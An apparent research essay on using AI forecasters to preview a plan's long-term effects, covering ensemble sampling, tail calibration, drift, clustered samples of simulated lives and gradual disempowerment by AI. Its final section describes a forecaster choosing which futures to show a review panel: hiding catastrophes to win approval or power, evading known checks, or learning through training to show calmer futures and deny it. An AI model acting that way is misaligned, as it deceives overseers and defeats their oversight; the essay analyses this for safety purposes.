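An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period, started from slightly different conditions or made with slightly different models. Weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts per ensemble. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) used neural networks to produce 7,424 15-day forecasts starting on each day of summer 2023. They ran 29 separately trained networks from 256 starting conditions each. Together, the forecasts cover 28,050 simulated years.

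The extra forecasts greatly reduced sampling error. For one day near Shreveport, Louisiana, a 58-member ensemble gave a 17% chance of extreme heat, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.6% to 28%. The large ensemble gave 18%, with an interval from 17.1% to 18.9%. It also included outcomes four standard deviations from the average, but capturing outcomes five standard deviations away would take about a million members.

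Mahesh and colleagues say the narrower interval covers only the uncertainty due to limited sampling. If all 29 networks underestimated the chance of extreme heat, the interval would be just as narrow around a number that was too low.

Mahesh and colleagues compared the large ensemble with the main European physics-based one. In about 3.5% of cases that summer, the observed temperature exceeded every physics-based forecast, and the large ensemble covered the great majority of these. But in 0.32% of cases, the large ensemble missed a temperature that the much smaller physics-based ensemble had included. A shortage of samples probably doesn't explain those misses. They suggest that the large ensemble's average may have been biased.

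### Forecasts beyond the historical record

More recent work shows that learned forecasters can go beyond local records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) responds to a study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, which found that three AI models underestimated both how often weather records fell and by how much. Each of those models produced a single forecast. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which falls short of the extremes even if the network has learned their probabilities accurately. A fairer test would be whether an ensemble gives record-breaking weather a reasonable probability.

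In two studies of forecasts for 2022, AI ensembles generally beat the European physics-based ensemble on record heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted the records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. The physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of records in this way, depending on how far ahead it was forecasting, while two AI ensembles missed 9–17% and 11–21%. Even a perfect ensemble of that size would miss some records, so these figures include sampling error as well as model error.

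Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further into the tail, at temperatures more than two standard deviations above the old record. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Two AI ensembles forecast it more than twice as often as it occurred, and two others only about two-thirds as often. All four AI ensembles still scored better than the physics-based one, so a better score didn't mean the probabilities were right. The comparison uses only 28 occurrences, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

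The physics-based ensemble predicted this extreme heat too often, but Wessel and colleagues, who used a lower threshold and a different reconstruction of the year's weather, found that it predicted record heat too rarely. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that changing the reconstruction alone can reverse a ranking. Even for temperature, which is measured all over the world, it is hard to tell whether a forecaster's tail probabilities are correct.

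Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI ensemble predicted tropical storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared in 2025. But it underestimated the strongest winds, and its spread of outcomes was still miscalibrated. A preview with the same weakness might correctly show which regions a famine would reach but understate how many people would die.

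These studies don't overturn the result of Sun and colleagues. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble weather the network has seen elsewhere in the world. Sun's networks could also transfer what they had learned between oceans. Learned forecasters can sometimes go beyond their data, but a panel would need evidence that its forecaster can do so for the particular catastrophe it fears.

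### Why an ordinary forecasting record is weak evidence

A forecaster's excellent record on thousands of questions about elections, prices and harvests is good evidence about its probabilities between, say, 5% and 95%, but much weaker evidence about a probability of 0.1%.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecaster that forecasts 70% when the true probability is 60% adds 0.01 to its average score. One that forecasts 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds only 0.000081, about 120 times less, even though it understated the risk tenfold. In 99 cases out of 100, the event doesn't happen, and this forecaster gets a better score than one that correctly forecast 1%.

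The weather studies show the same effect. Sun's networks trained without strong storms matched the others on ordinary measures of global weather. Mahesh and colleagues increased an ensemble from 58 members to 7,424, and its overall scores improved by less than about 5%. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test*, a 2026 study of a neural network that simulates the ocean, found that better scores on common measures during training didn't guarantee better results for the climate of 6,000 years ago.

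By the rule of three, directly checking a forecaster's 0.1% probabilities would take about 3,000 independent events to which it had given that probability. The panel might find thousands of unlikely events to test over the next month, but it could not find thousands of fifty-year plans for the world's food. It would have to assume that a forecaster good at judging small short-term risks is also good at judging the large long-term one, where errors can compound over the decades.

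Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk model on smaller, more common disasters. This is worth doing, since a forecaster that gets ordinary crop failures wrong shouldn't be trusted to forecast famines. But Sun's networks trained without strong storms would have passed such a test, because they forecast Category 1 and 2 storms about as well as the other networks did, and they still failed on Category 5 storms.

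Developers could adapt the experiment into a harder test by removing a class of past disasters from the training data and checking whether the forecaster still assigns such disasters a reasonable probability. They would have to retrain the forecaster from scratch, because one already trained on reports of a famine may retain that information. Training one FourCastNet network took about a week on four processors. For a system able to forecast a plan's effects on the whole world, retraining could be enormously expensive.

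### Language models that write the futures

A forecaster that describes futures in words might well be a language model, trained first on a large body of text and then further, often on people's ratings of its answers. *PRISM* (2026) describes a side effect called mode collapse, in which the model's answers concentrate on a few familiar kinds. Repeated samples follow the same paths, and rare answers become harder to find. A forecaster with this problem might explain the crop disease correctly when asked, yet almost never write a future in which the disease spreads.

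One proposed cause is typicality bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their ratings makes the model's output more typical. A rater might find a future of steady improvement more natural than one in which three unlikely failures coincide, even if the forecaster should sometimes produce the second.

Researchers dispute how serious the loss of variety is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined its central results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Their analysis contradicts the original paper's best-known example, that answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into just two groups. They also object that the paper compared answers to the same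 request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the effect is real. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. This research concerns creative writing more than forecasting, so it is only indirect evidence about previews.

One such prompt, called Verbalized Sampling, asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, and a program then draws from that list. For example, a model asked for five jokes about coffee might give one a probability of 0.35 and another 0.25. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. On a set of simple questions with 20 answers, GPT-4o, an older model, reached 67% coverage when asked for everything and 62% with a verbalized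 version of the same prompt. With up to 1,000 answers, the figures were 94% and 92%.

More variety doesn't make the probabilities correct. Prompting the forecaster for unusual futures selects for them, so the panel can't estimate the chance of famine by counting how many of those futures include a famine. He and Lim note that reliable simulation is feasible in well-defined settings, such as games and running code, and much harder in open-ended ones. In a game, a program can calculate how often each outcome should occur and compare that with the model's samples, but nobody can do the same for a forecast of the next fifty years.

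A panel can at least check whether the forecaster is consistent. The panel asks for the probability of famine, has the forecaster generate 1,000 futures under an ordinary prompt, and has a computer count those with a famine. If the stated probability is 1%, about ten futures should include one. A count of zero or one would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 tries, so it would be strong evidence that the stated probability and the sampled futures don't match, and that at least one of them is wrong. The panel could then investigate before reading any of the futures. A forecaster with no information about the crop disease would still pass this test, because it would give a famine caused by the disease a probability of zero and never generate one.

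## Harm that builds up slowly or after the preview ends

Even with a perfect forecaster, the panel's 20 futures cover only the first 50 years, and the plan's effects last longer. Reviewers see only those early years, even if the futures are chosen at random. If the plan waters its crops from underground reserves that run dry in year 70, a famine may be certain, yet none of the 50-year futures will contain it, however many the panel samples.

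### A small risk every year

Suppose the plan carries a 0.1% risk each year of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction. The miss formula applies to years as well as futures, so the chance of avoiding the catastrophe for *t* years is 0.999ᵗ. The cumulative risk is 4.9% over 50 years and 63% over 1,000.

If a plan has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it will probably cause one within 1,000 years. Twenty simulated futures of 50 years each also cover 1,000 years in total, but the chance that none of them shows a catastrophe is still 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.

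At the usual 95% confidence level, a preview that shows no catastrophe rules out only yearly risks above about 0.3%. A yearly risk of 0.3% means a 95% chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

Sampling more futures would help the panel estimate the risk during the first 50 years, but not afterwards. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe stays at 0.1% forever under one plan, while under another it starts at 0.1% and halves every 50 years as people learn to run things more safely. The first plan is certain to end in catastrophe, while the second has less than a 10% chance of ever doing so. Both are equally dangerous for the first 50 years, so the panel can't distinguish them by counting catastrophes in 50-year futures.

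### A small push in one direction

Drift is a small change in one direction that accumulates over a long time. Suppose the plan reduces ordinary people's influence over how society is run by 0.02σ each year, where σ is the typical size of the random yearly ups and downs from elections, recessions and other events. Suppose also that these shocks are independent and permanent. After *t* years the drift adds up to 0.02σ × *t*. The shocks partly cancel, so the spread they produce grows only as σ × √*t*.

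| Years | Total drift | Spread from random shocks | Futures in which people have lost influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1σ | 7σ | 56% |
| 1,000 | 20σ | 32σ | 74% |
| 2,500 | 50σ | 50σ | 84% |
| 10,000 | 200σ | 100σ | 98% |

After 50 years, people would lose influence in 11 of a typical panel's 20 futures and gain it in 9, which looks like chance. Averaging the 20 futures reduces the random error to about 1.6σ, so the drift of 1σ is about 0.63 standard errors from zero. Statisticians usually want about 2, and the panel would need 200 futures to expect that. After 10,000 years, people have lost influence in nearly every future.

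Reviewers may miss the change over the 50 years if they see only a snapshot, such as a description of life in year 50. If people make 40% of the important decisions about food that year, the share could have recovered from 20% or fallen from 80%. A figure for each year would show which.

How much a full trajectory helps to detect drift depends on whether the shocks are temporary or permanent. If they are temporary, like the effect of bad weather on one harvest, comparing the first and last years of a single future gives a typical z-score of 0.7. Fitting a line through all 50 years gives 2.0, and doing this for 20 futures gives about 9, so the drift would be obvious. If the shocks are permanent, as in the table, the years in between add nothing, because the total change already contains all the evidence about the drift.

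### Prosperity without control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a drift that could end in human extinction without a sudden AI takeover. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, the need disappears. A government funded by taxes from AI companies could, like one funded by oil revenue, have less reason to listen to its citizens.

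They expect competition to speed this up, since a company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Fixing one part of the problem can also make another part worse. For example, if the state supports people who can no longer earn wages, they become more dependent on it at a time when it relies less on them.

In a milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, the economy grows quickly, crime falls, public services improve, and people live comfortably on investments or a basic income. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. A panel reading 50 life stories from this world might find most of them happier than lives today. Nothing in the stories would look like a catastrophe, although people would be losing the ability to decide what the economy is for.

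Severe harm could begin after the preview ends. AI systems might outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities. By then, AI-run security forces might be able to stop protests before they start, so noticing the problem wouldn't be enough to reverse it.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the convincing stories of people gradually losing power to AI either need misaligned AI, which doesn't do what people want, or leave a few people with most of the power. If wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme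 concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is a good reason to give total disempowerment a lower probability, but a preview could miss a concentration of power in the same way. The 50 people might live comfortably while a small elite takes control.

The essay also argues that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, when they will understand the problems better and have AI to help. That assumes people will still be willing and able to respond. Yet the essay describes a world in which people stop caring about what happens 20 years ahead and prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and it says this version was more convincing than expected.

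In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios treat society as passive and include only feedback that makes things worse. People often resist disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and unions in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Such resistance could slow or reverse the drift.

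In the drift calculation, if society undid 5% of the accumulated change each year, the average loss of influence would level off at 0.4σ instead of reaching 200σ after 10,000 years. Jedlička expects some correction of this kind, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will weaken the means of making it. Nobody can safely extend a 50-year trend over thousands of years without knowing how strong the correction will be.

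### Errors in longer simulations

A longer preview could catch this harm, but it brings back the trade-off in lookahead depth that He and Lim describe. Many simulators predict one step, treat that prediction as fact and predict the next step from it, so a mistake in year 3 carries over into year 4.

In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this with simulators that predict events in text. One test used CEO-Bench, a simulated business. Given the company's history and next few actions, each method had to predict the company's cash, subscribers, enterprise customers' seats and open issues. Higher scores are better.

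| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changes | 90.1 | 74.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Trained model, one step at a time | 92.5 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| Wang and colleagues' new method | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |

Every method became less accurate the further ahead it predicted. But GPT-5.2's lead over a baseline that assumes nothing changes grew from about 3 points to 10, so a forecast can become less accurate and still be useful. The new method processes the whole series of actions at once and lists the changes each one causes, without feeding its predictions back in as input.

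To see how a mistake spreads, Wang and colleagues gave the simulators a description of the company that falsely included a loss of $5,000 a week. A step-by-step version then scored 8 to 14 points lower at every distance from one to ten steps, while the new method scored 1.7 points lower on average.

Some of the errors would hide gradual change. One model that predicted the end result in a single jump tended to repeat the latest figures it had seen, so it missed the accumulated loss of subscribers when customers kept cancelling. A forecaster that made the same error would show a stable society while the real one slowly changed.

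Wang and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts depended on the company's actions. Starting from the same history, the company could pursue aggressive growth, cut costs or follow a third set of actions. Only the new method passed both statistical tests of whether a method's predictions matched the actions it was given. A forecaster that failed such a test might produce much the same preview for a good plan and a bad one.

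Other simulators show the same problem, though errors grow at very different speeds. *PAN* (2025) found that every model it tested became less consistent as sequences grew from one action to nine, and that a good result at the first step didn't guarantee one at the ninth. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), one model started out accurate but its errors grew exponentially, while three others degraded less. Errors fell in a task with a spinning object, probably because the object came to rest and became easier to predict. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), one robot simulator strayed badly in several 100-step runs, starting around step 50, and a version with better training strayed less.

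Better design clearly helps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, to derive a limit on error that grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that "none eliminates the problem." The evidence also comes from short simulations of games, robots and one small business, so a panel can't use it to tell how quickly a 1,000-year forecast of the world would go wrong.

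Slow drift is especially hard to forecast because the forecast errors can be as large as the drift. In the example, an optimistic error of 0.02σ a year would cancel the drift completely. With permanent shocks, an estimate of the yearly drift from 100 years of records would have a standard error of 0.1σ, five times the drift. Getting the standard error down to 0.01σ would take 10,000 years of records. A forecast based on an understanding of what causes the drift could be more accurate, but if the forecast only extended past trends, the drift in a 10,000-year preview would be mostly a guess.

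### Measuring trends

The panel can learn more from the first 50 years instead of lengthening the preview. A computer could measure people's influence in 10,000 futures without anyone having to read them. In the drift example, this would give a z-score of about 14.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking workers' share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, which is a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. They acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for how well a society serves its members. A fall in workers' share of income might mean that people are losing control, or that they have better things to do than work. Such a trend gives the panel a reason to investigate, but the panel still has to judge whether it shows harm.

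### Testing whether people can turn back

A reversal test would check whether people could still abandon the plan in year 50. The forecaster would take each of the 20 futures, have the people in it try to end the plan, and simulate the next ten years. Those people might find that nobody remembers how to farm without the AI, or that the government ignores them.

A small panel could detect a distant danger by looking for its earlier cause. A catastrophe in year 300 is outside the preview, but the loss of control that makes it unavoidable might happen in year 40 and appear in most futures, in which case twenty samples are enough to find it.

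The test would miss a point of no return in year 60, and it relies on the forecaster to predict a political struggle correctly. Also, not every irreversible change is bad. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauges, where a British law of 1846 helped fix a choice that later became hard to change but has caused most passengers little trouble.

### Approving the plan for five years at a time

The panel could also approve the plan for five years at a time and require a new 50-year preview before each renewal. In the underground water example, the preview for the renewal in year 25 would run to year 75. The famine would now appear in the futures, and people would have 45 years to find more water.

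Each new preview would also start from what had really happened. *From Word to World* (2025) found that language-model simulators stayed 91–96% consistent in three well-structured text environments but drifted in open-ended ones. With one AI agent, consistency was 56%, but starting the simulation from real search results raised it to nearly 100%. Renewals would also let the panel check the previous forecast against five years of events.

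Renewal does little to protect against a sudden catastrophe. If the risk is 0.1% a year, each five-year approval means accepting about a 0.5% chance of disaster, and there may be no warning. Renewal can also miss drift if reviewers compare each period only with the last one. In the earlier example, people's influence drifts by 0.1σ in five years, while random changes are about 2.2σ. Comparing with the start is better, but reviewers can observe only one real history, and after 50 years its expected z-score would be just 0.14.

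Renewal works better for things that normally stay steady. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of US national income has been around 60% for over a century, so a fall to 50% would stand out. The panel should write down such figures at the start, because reviewers who grew up under the plan may regard its effects as normal.

The plan should also end automatically unless people renew it. The reversal test should come before each vote to check that the plan can still be ended, because a five-year approval is in effect permanent if nobody can switch the system off after launch.

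## Harm that falls on a few people within each future

A plan can go well for nearly everyone and still ruin millions of lives within the 50 years of the preview. If it seriously harms 0.1% of eight billion people, it harms 8 million. Even if every future includes this harm, the panel can miss it by reading only about people who weren't harmed. If a preview follows 50 randomly chosen people in one future, the chance that none of them is among the 8 million is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%.

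### A thousand lives in twenty futures

With 20 futures, the panel reads 1,000 lives, and the chance of missing the harm drops to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Suppose instead that the plan harms 1% of people in a tenth of futures and nobody in the rest, perhaps because the harm only follows a severe drought. The average rate is still 0.1%. The panel sees no harmed life in a sampled future if there is no drought (probability 0.9), or if there is a drought but all 50 lives it reads are unharmed (probability 0.1 × 0.99⁵⁰). These probabilities add up to 0.9605, so the chance of missing the harm in all 20 futures is 0.9605²⁰, or 45%.

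Survey statisticians call this clustering. Fifty interviews in one village say less about a country than one interview in each of 50 villages, because neighbours tend to live alike. The design effect measures the loss. It is the variance of an estimate from the clustered sample, divided by the variance from the same number of people drawn independently. Kish and colleagues (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, give it as

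design effect = 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ,

where *n* is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the average correlation between them. In a preview, each future is a cluster of 50. If sharing a future says nothing about whether two people suffer the harm, ρ is 0. If everyone in a future shares the same fate, ρ is 1. In the drought example ρ is only about 0.009, but multiplied by 49 it gives a design effect of 1.44, so the 1,000 lives are worth about 694 independent ones.

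| Who suffers the harm | Chance that the panel sees no victim | Design effect | Independent lives that the 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of people in every future | 37% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1% of people in 10% of futures | 45% | 1.4 | 694 |
| 10% of people in 1% of futures | 82% | 5.9 | 171 |
| Everyone in 0.1% of futures | 98% | 50 | 20 |

The design effect describes the error in an estimated rate, so it gives only a rough prediction of the chance of seeing no victim. Putting 694 lives into the miss formula gives 50%, not 45%.

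If the panel read one life from each of 1,000 futures, it would avoid clustering and miss the harm 37% of the time in every row of the table. The reading would still take four weeks. But a single biography may not explain what kind of world its subject lives in, while 50 from the same future help to explain each other. If the panel read five lives from each of 200 futures, it would miss the harm in the third row 44% of the time instead of 82%.

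All these figures assume that reviewers recognise a victim of the plan when they read about one. But some people do badly in any large population. If 1% of people would suffer a similar harm without the plan and 1.1% with it, 1,000 lives would include about 10 sufferers without the plan and 11 with it, and chance alone typically moves each count by about 3. For the expected difference to reach two standard errors, the panel would need about 83,000 independent lives with the plan and as many without it. That is too many for the panel to read, though a computer could count the sufferers.

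### Random victims and the same victims every time

Suppose one of the plan's new medicines kills one person in a thousand, and nobody can predict whom. Or suppose that in every future the plan floods a river delta where 8 million people live. If the panel draws 1,000 lives at random, it has a 37% chance of missing the harm in either case. But before the plan starts, everyone on Earth faces a 0.1% risk from the medicine, whereas the flood is certain to hit the people of the delta and endangers no one else.

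Reviewers can't see either harm in an average. If an ordinary life today scores 100, and the plan raises that to 101 for everyone except the victims, who get 0, average welfare rises to 100.9 in both cases. A chart of the average would show a modest success.

Averaging each group's scores over futures would reveal the harm from the flood, since delta residents would score 0 and everyone else 101. But every group would still average 100.9 with the medicine, so to detect that harm the panel needs a measure of the spread within each future, such as the share of people whose lives fall below some level.

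### What different ethical views need to see

Suppose each of the 8 million victims loses 40 years of life, and everyone else gains a month. The victims lose 320 million years, and the others gain about 666 million. Someone who judges plans by total welfare, as utilitarians do, would approve of this one if nothing else were at stake. A random sample of lives suits that view because its average is an unbiased estimate of everyone's average. The estimate can still be far off, since a panel that happened to include no victims would show an average gain of a month when the true average is about 16 days.

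Other views give extra weight to the worst-off people, or consider only them. Random lives are poor evidence for anyone who holds such a view. The worst-off of 50 randomly chosen people is, on average, at about the second percentile, so around 157 million people in that future would be worse off than anyone in the preview. Reviewers who hold these views need to see the lives of the very worst off. If the forecaster simulates everyone, a computer could find those lives, but somebody first has to decide how to measure how well a life goes.

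A third approach, often called contractualism, requires a plan to be justifiable to each person it affects. It compares complaints one at a time and never adds them together. A person who loses 40 years of life has a much stronger complaint than someone who misses out on an extra month, however many people miss out.

Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether a person's complaint depends on their prospects beforehand or on what happens to them. For the medicine, a 0.1% chance of losing 40 years is an expected loss of about 15 days, less than the month gained, so each person might reasonably accept it in advance. Nobody could offer the people of the delta that justification. A reviewer who judges by prospects therefore needs to follow the same group through many futures, while one who judges by results needs to see the worst-off person in each future, whoever that is.

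The choice of which lives to show favours some ethical views over others. A panel whose members disagree about ethics could ask for random lives, worst-off lives and a few groups followed throughout, each labelled so that reviewers don't mistake the worst-off lives for typical ones.

### Reserving places for small groups

Stratified sampling divides a population into groups (strata) and draws a set number of people from each. Oversampling draws more people from a small group than its share of the population would give. If the preview reserves one of its 50 places in each future for someone from the delta, the panel will read 20 delta lives, one from each future, and all of them will include the flood. Even if the plan harmed only half the delta's residents, fewer than one preview in a million would show 20 unharmed delta lives.

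Someone then has to weight each group's results by its share of the population. If 20 delta lives end in disaster and the other 980 are fine, a simple count implies that the plan ruins 2% of lives, but the correct, weighted figure is 0.1%.

Stratified sampling does not help find the victims of the medicine, because they have no known trait in common. It also leaves fewer places for everyone outside the chosen groups. If the panel reserves 20 places in each future for 20 named groups, it has 600 randomly chosen lives left in total, and its chance of missing a harm to 0.1% of people outside those groups rises from 37% to 55%.

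The main obstacle is that someone must name the groups beforehand. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, more than the number of lives the panel can read. People also tend to list the groups they already know and can reach. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, studied how models portray 16 groups in America, chosen partly by whom they could recruit online. They acknowledge that many other groups may be affected and that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet.

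The plan might create the group it harms. Suppose it replaces wheat with a new crop that people with one rare gene variant can't digest. Nobody has a reason to list those people as a group before the crop is grown. Drawing some lives at random gives them some chance of appearing in the sample, which is a good reason not to fill every place with named groups.

A computer could also work backwards from the people who fare worst in thousands of futures, looking for traits they share. With enough traits to compare, some will match by coincidence, so it should test any pattern on new futures. It could only find traits that the forecaster recorded, so it would miss the gene variant if the simulated people had no genes.

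### Simulated people who are too alike

The calculations above assume that the 50 life stories vary as much as real lives would, but stories written by a language model may vary less. Language models show a general loss of variety, and there is also specific evidence about how they portray members of a group.

Wang and colleagues asked people from each of their 16 groups open-ended questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society, and had four language models answer as members of the same groups. The study used 3,200 human participants and collected 100 answers per group from each source. The models' answers varied less than the human participants' answers on nearly every measure of diversity, for nearly every group. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Models answering as non-binary people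 often described having their pronouns ignored, while the human participants included someone who uses both "he" and "they".

Wang and colleagues attribute models' narrow range of answers to training, which rewards a model for producing likely text, so the common answer crowds out the others. They tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, but GPT-4's output became incoherent before its answers were as diverse as people's.

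Newer models have the same problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans and had them answer political surveys. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as it does in people's. The most advanced model tested, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the worst. Within each party, its answers had 41% of the spread of people's answers.

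Bang and colleagues also found that the usual remedies add the wrong kind of variety. Raising the temperature, adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes or inventing a backstory makes a simulated person more likely to change their answer when asked the same question again, whereas real people mostly give the same answer. In a preview, this could produce a farmer whose fortunes change at random, when reviewers need to see farmers who differ from each other in lasting ways. The paper's own method gives each simulated person stable traits, including values and particular issues on which they depart from their party. Among methods compared at equal consistency, it best reproduced how people's opinions on different issues are related, on all three surveys and for both open models tested. It helped GPT-6.1-Sol only partly.

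Some of the shrinkage comes from predicting the most likely result for each person, which leaves out unusual results whether or not the forecaster is a language model. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicted individual answers to a Taiwanese election survey. The predictions of three language models had 67–85% of the true spread, and those of a random forest, an ordinary statistical method, had 72%. If 10% of farmers would lose their farms, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, the best guess for each farmer is that he keeps his. A forecaster that wrote 50 best guesses would therefore show no losses. It should instead draw each life at random from the possibilities, but the party results suggest that current models would get some of those possibilities wrong.

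Oversampling has a further problem if the model can't portray the group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, note that one wave of a large US survey includes only about thirty Black Republicans, so researchers are tempted to simulate a thousand. They tested whether models use both race and party when simulating such a person. Each model makes characteristic errors when it simulates Black respondents and different ones when it simulates Republicans. If it combined the two identities, its errors for Black Republicans should resemble the sum of the two sets.

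Across eight models and 15 survey waves, the errors for a single identity were the better match in 75–82% of cases. The researchers calculated that the figure would be about 40% for a model that fully combined two identities and 84% for one that always dropped one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than older models, and telling models to consider both identities didn't help. The models dropped race and religion especially often, the two characteristics that most affected real people's opinions. A preview that reserved places for poor members of a religious minority might therefore show the lives of poor people in general.

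Reviewers wouldn't necessarily detect this from overall statistics. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured how far each real survey respondent was from the most similar simulated one. For the respondents who were hardest to match, six language models produced distances 20–37% greater than the corresponding distance between real people. Adjusting the models' answers to each question so that the totals matched the human totals reduced the gap but didn't close it. A simple statistical model came within 4–9%, though it had the advantage of being fitted to the same respondents. The people hardest to match have unusual combinations of answers, and a small harmed group may well consist of such people.

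Models can simulate people more accurately when given more information about each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since updated with newer models), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. Given only a person's demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 60.4% of their survey answers. Given the interview and other survey answers, it predicted 72.8%. The participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later. The added information also closed 57% of the gap between simulated and real variation, but it didn't improve predictions of how people behaved in games played for money.

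Nobody can interview people 50 years in the future, but interviewing the delta's present residents would surely improve a forecast of how the flood would affect them. All these studies also concern opinions and choices, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model would understate differences in health or income.

A panel could test that by having the forecaster simulate lives from a past decade and comparing them with official records. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) recommends checking variation within groups as well as differences between them. It also warns against judging a simulation by how realistic it seems, because participants sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes. In its example, a city's simulation shows conservative residents all preferring paper forms, which could lead planners to cut back on digital outreach to them. Income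 and mortality records would reveal similar errors about wealth and health, but only for groups that the records distinguish.

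## When the forecaster chooses which futures to show

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the 20 futures are a random sample. If the forecaster chooses them, the panel can receive 20 futures without a catastrophe for a plan that usually ends in one, even if every future shown is a genuine draw from an accurate forecast distribution.

### Twenty clean futures out of a hundred

Suppose the plan leads to catastrophe in 80% of futures. The forecaster draws 100 futures at random and shows the panel 20 of them. On average, 20 of the 100 are clean, and the chance that at least 20 are clean is

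P = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 20 to 100,

which comes to 54%. So more than half the time, the forecaster can fill the whole preview with clean futures. With 20 random draws, the panel would see a clean set about once in 100 trillion previews.

| Probability of catastrophe | Clean preview from 20 random draws | Clean preview possible from 100 draws | Clean preview possible from 1,000 draws |
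|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | almost always | almost always |
| 50% | one in a million | almost always | almost always |
| 80% | one in 100 trillion | 54% | almost always |
| 90% | practically never | 0.2% | almost always |
| 98% | practically never | practically never | 53% |

If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the forecaster needs about 20/(1 − *p*) draws to have a roughly even chance of finding 20 clean futures. For a plan that fails 99.9% of the time, that is 20,000 draws. Generating them takes computing time, but the panel still reads only 20.

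An auditor would find nothing wrong with the preview, because each future would be consistent and plausible, and the records would confirm that the forecaster generated it. The panel gets a false impression because it never received the other 80 futures, so more careful study of the 20 it did receive can't correct that impression.

The forecaster can also choose which lives to show within a future. If the plan ruins one life in ten in a population of 8 billion, 7.2 billion people are unharmed, and the forecaster can pick all 50 people in the preview from among them.

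### Why a forecaster might select

A hostile forecaster leaves out the catastrophes on purpose. It might want the plan approved because it wrote the plan, or because the plan would give it more power. It would also adapt to any check it knew about.

Selection can also arise from training, without any intention to deceive. Suppose developers reward the forecaster whenever reviewers approve a plan. If a plan carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, an honest random preview will include a catastrophe 18% of the time, and the panel will presumably reject the plan. A version of the forecaster that leans towards calmer futures wins approval more often, so training strengthens the habit. The real catastrophe would be the evidence against it, but that happens in one case in a hundred and perhaps 40 years later, long after the training has ended. Asked whether it had hidden anything, this forecaster might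 say no and have no information to the contrary. (The same pressure can shape the plan itself, which is how siren worlds arise.)

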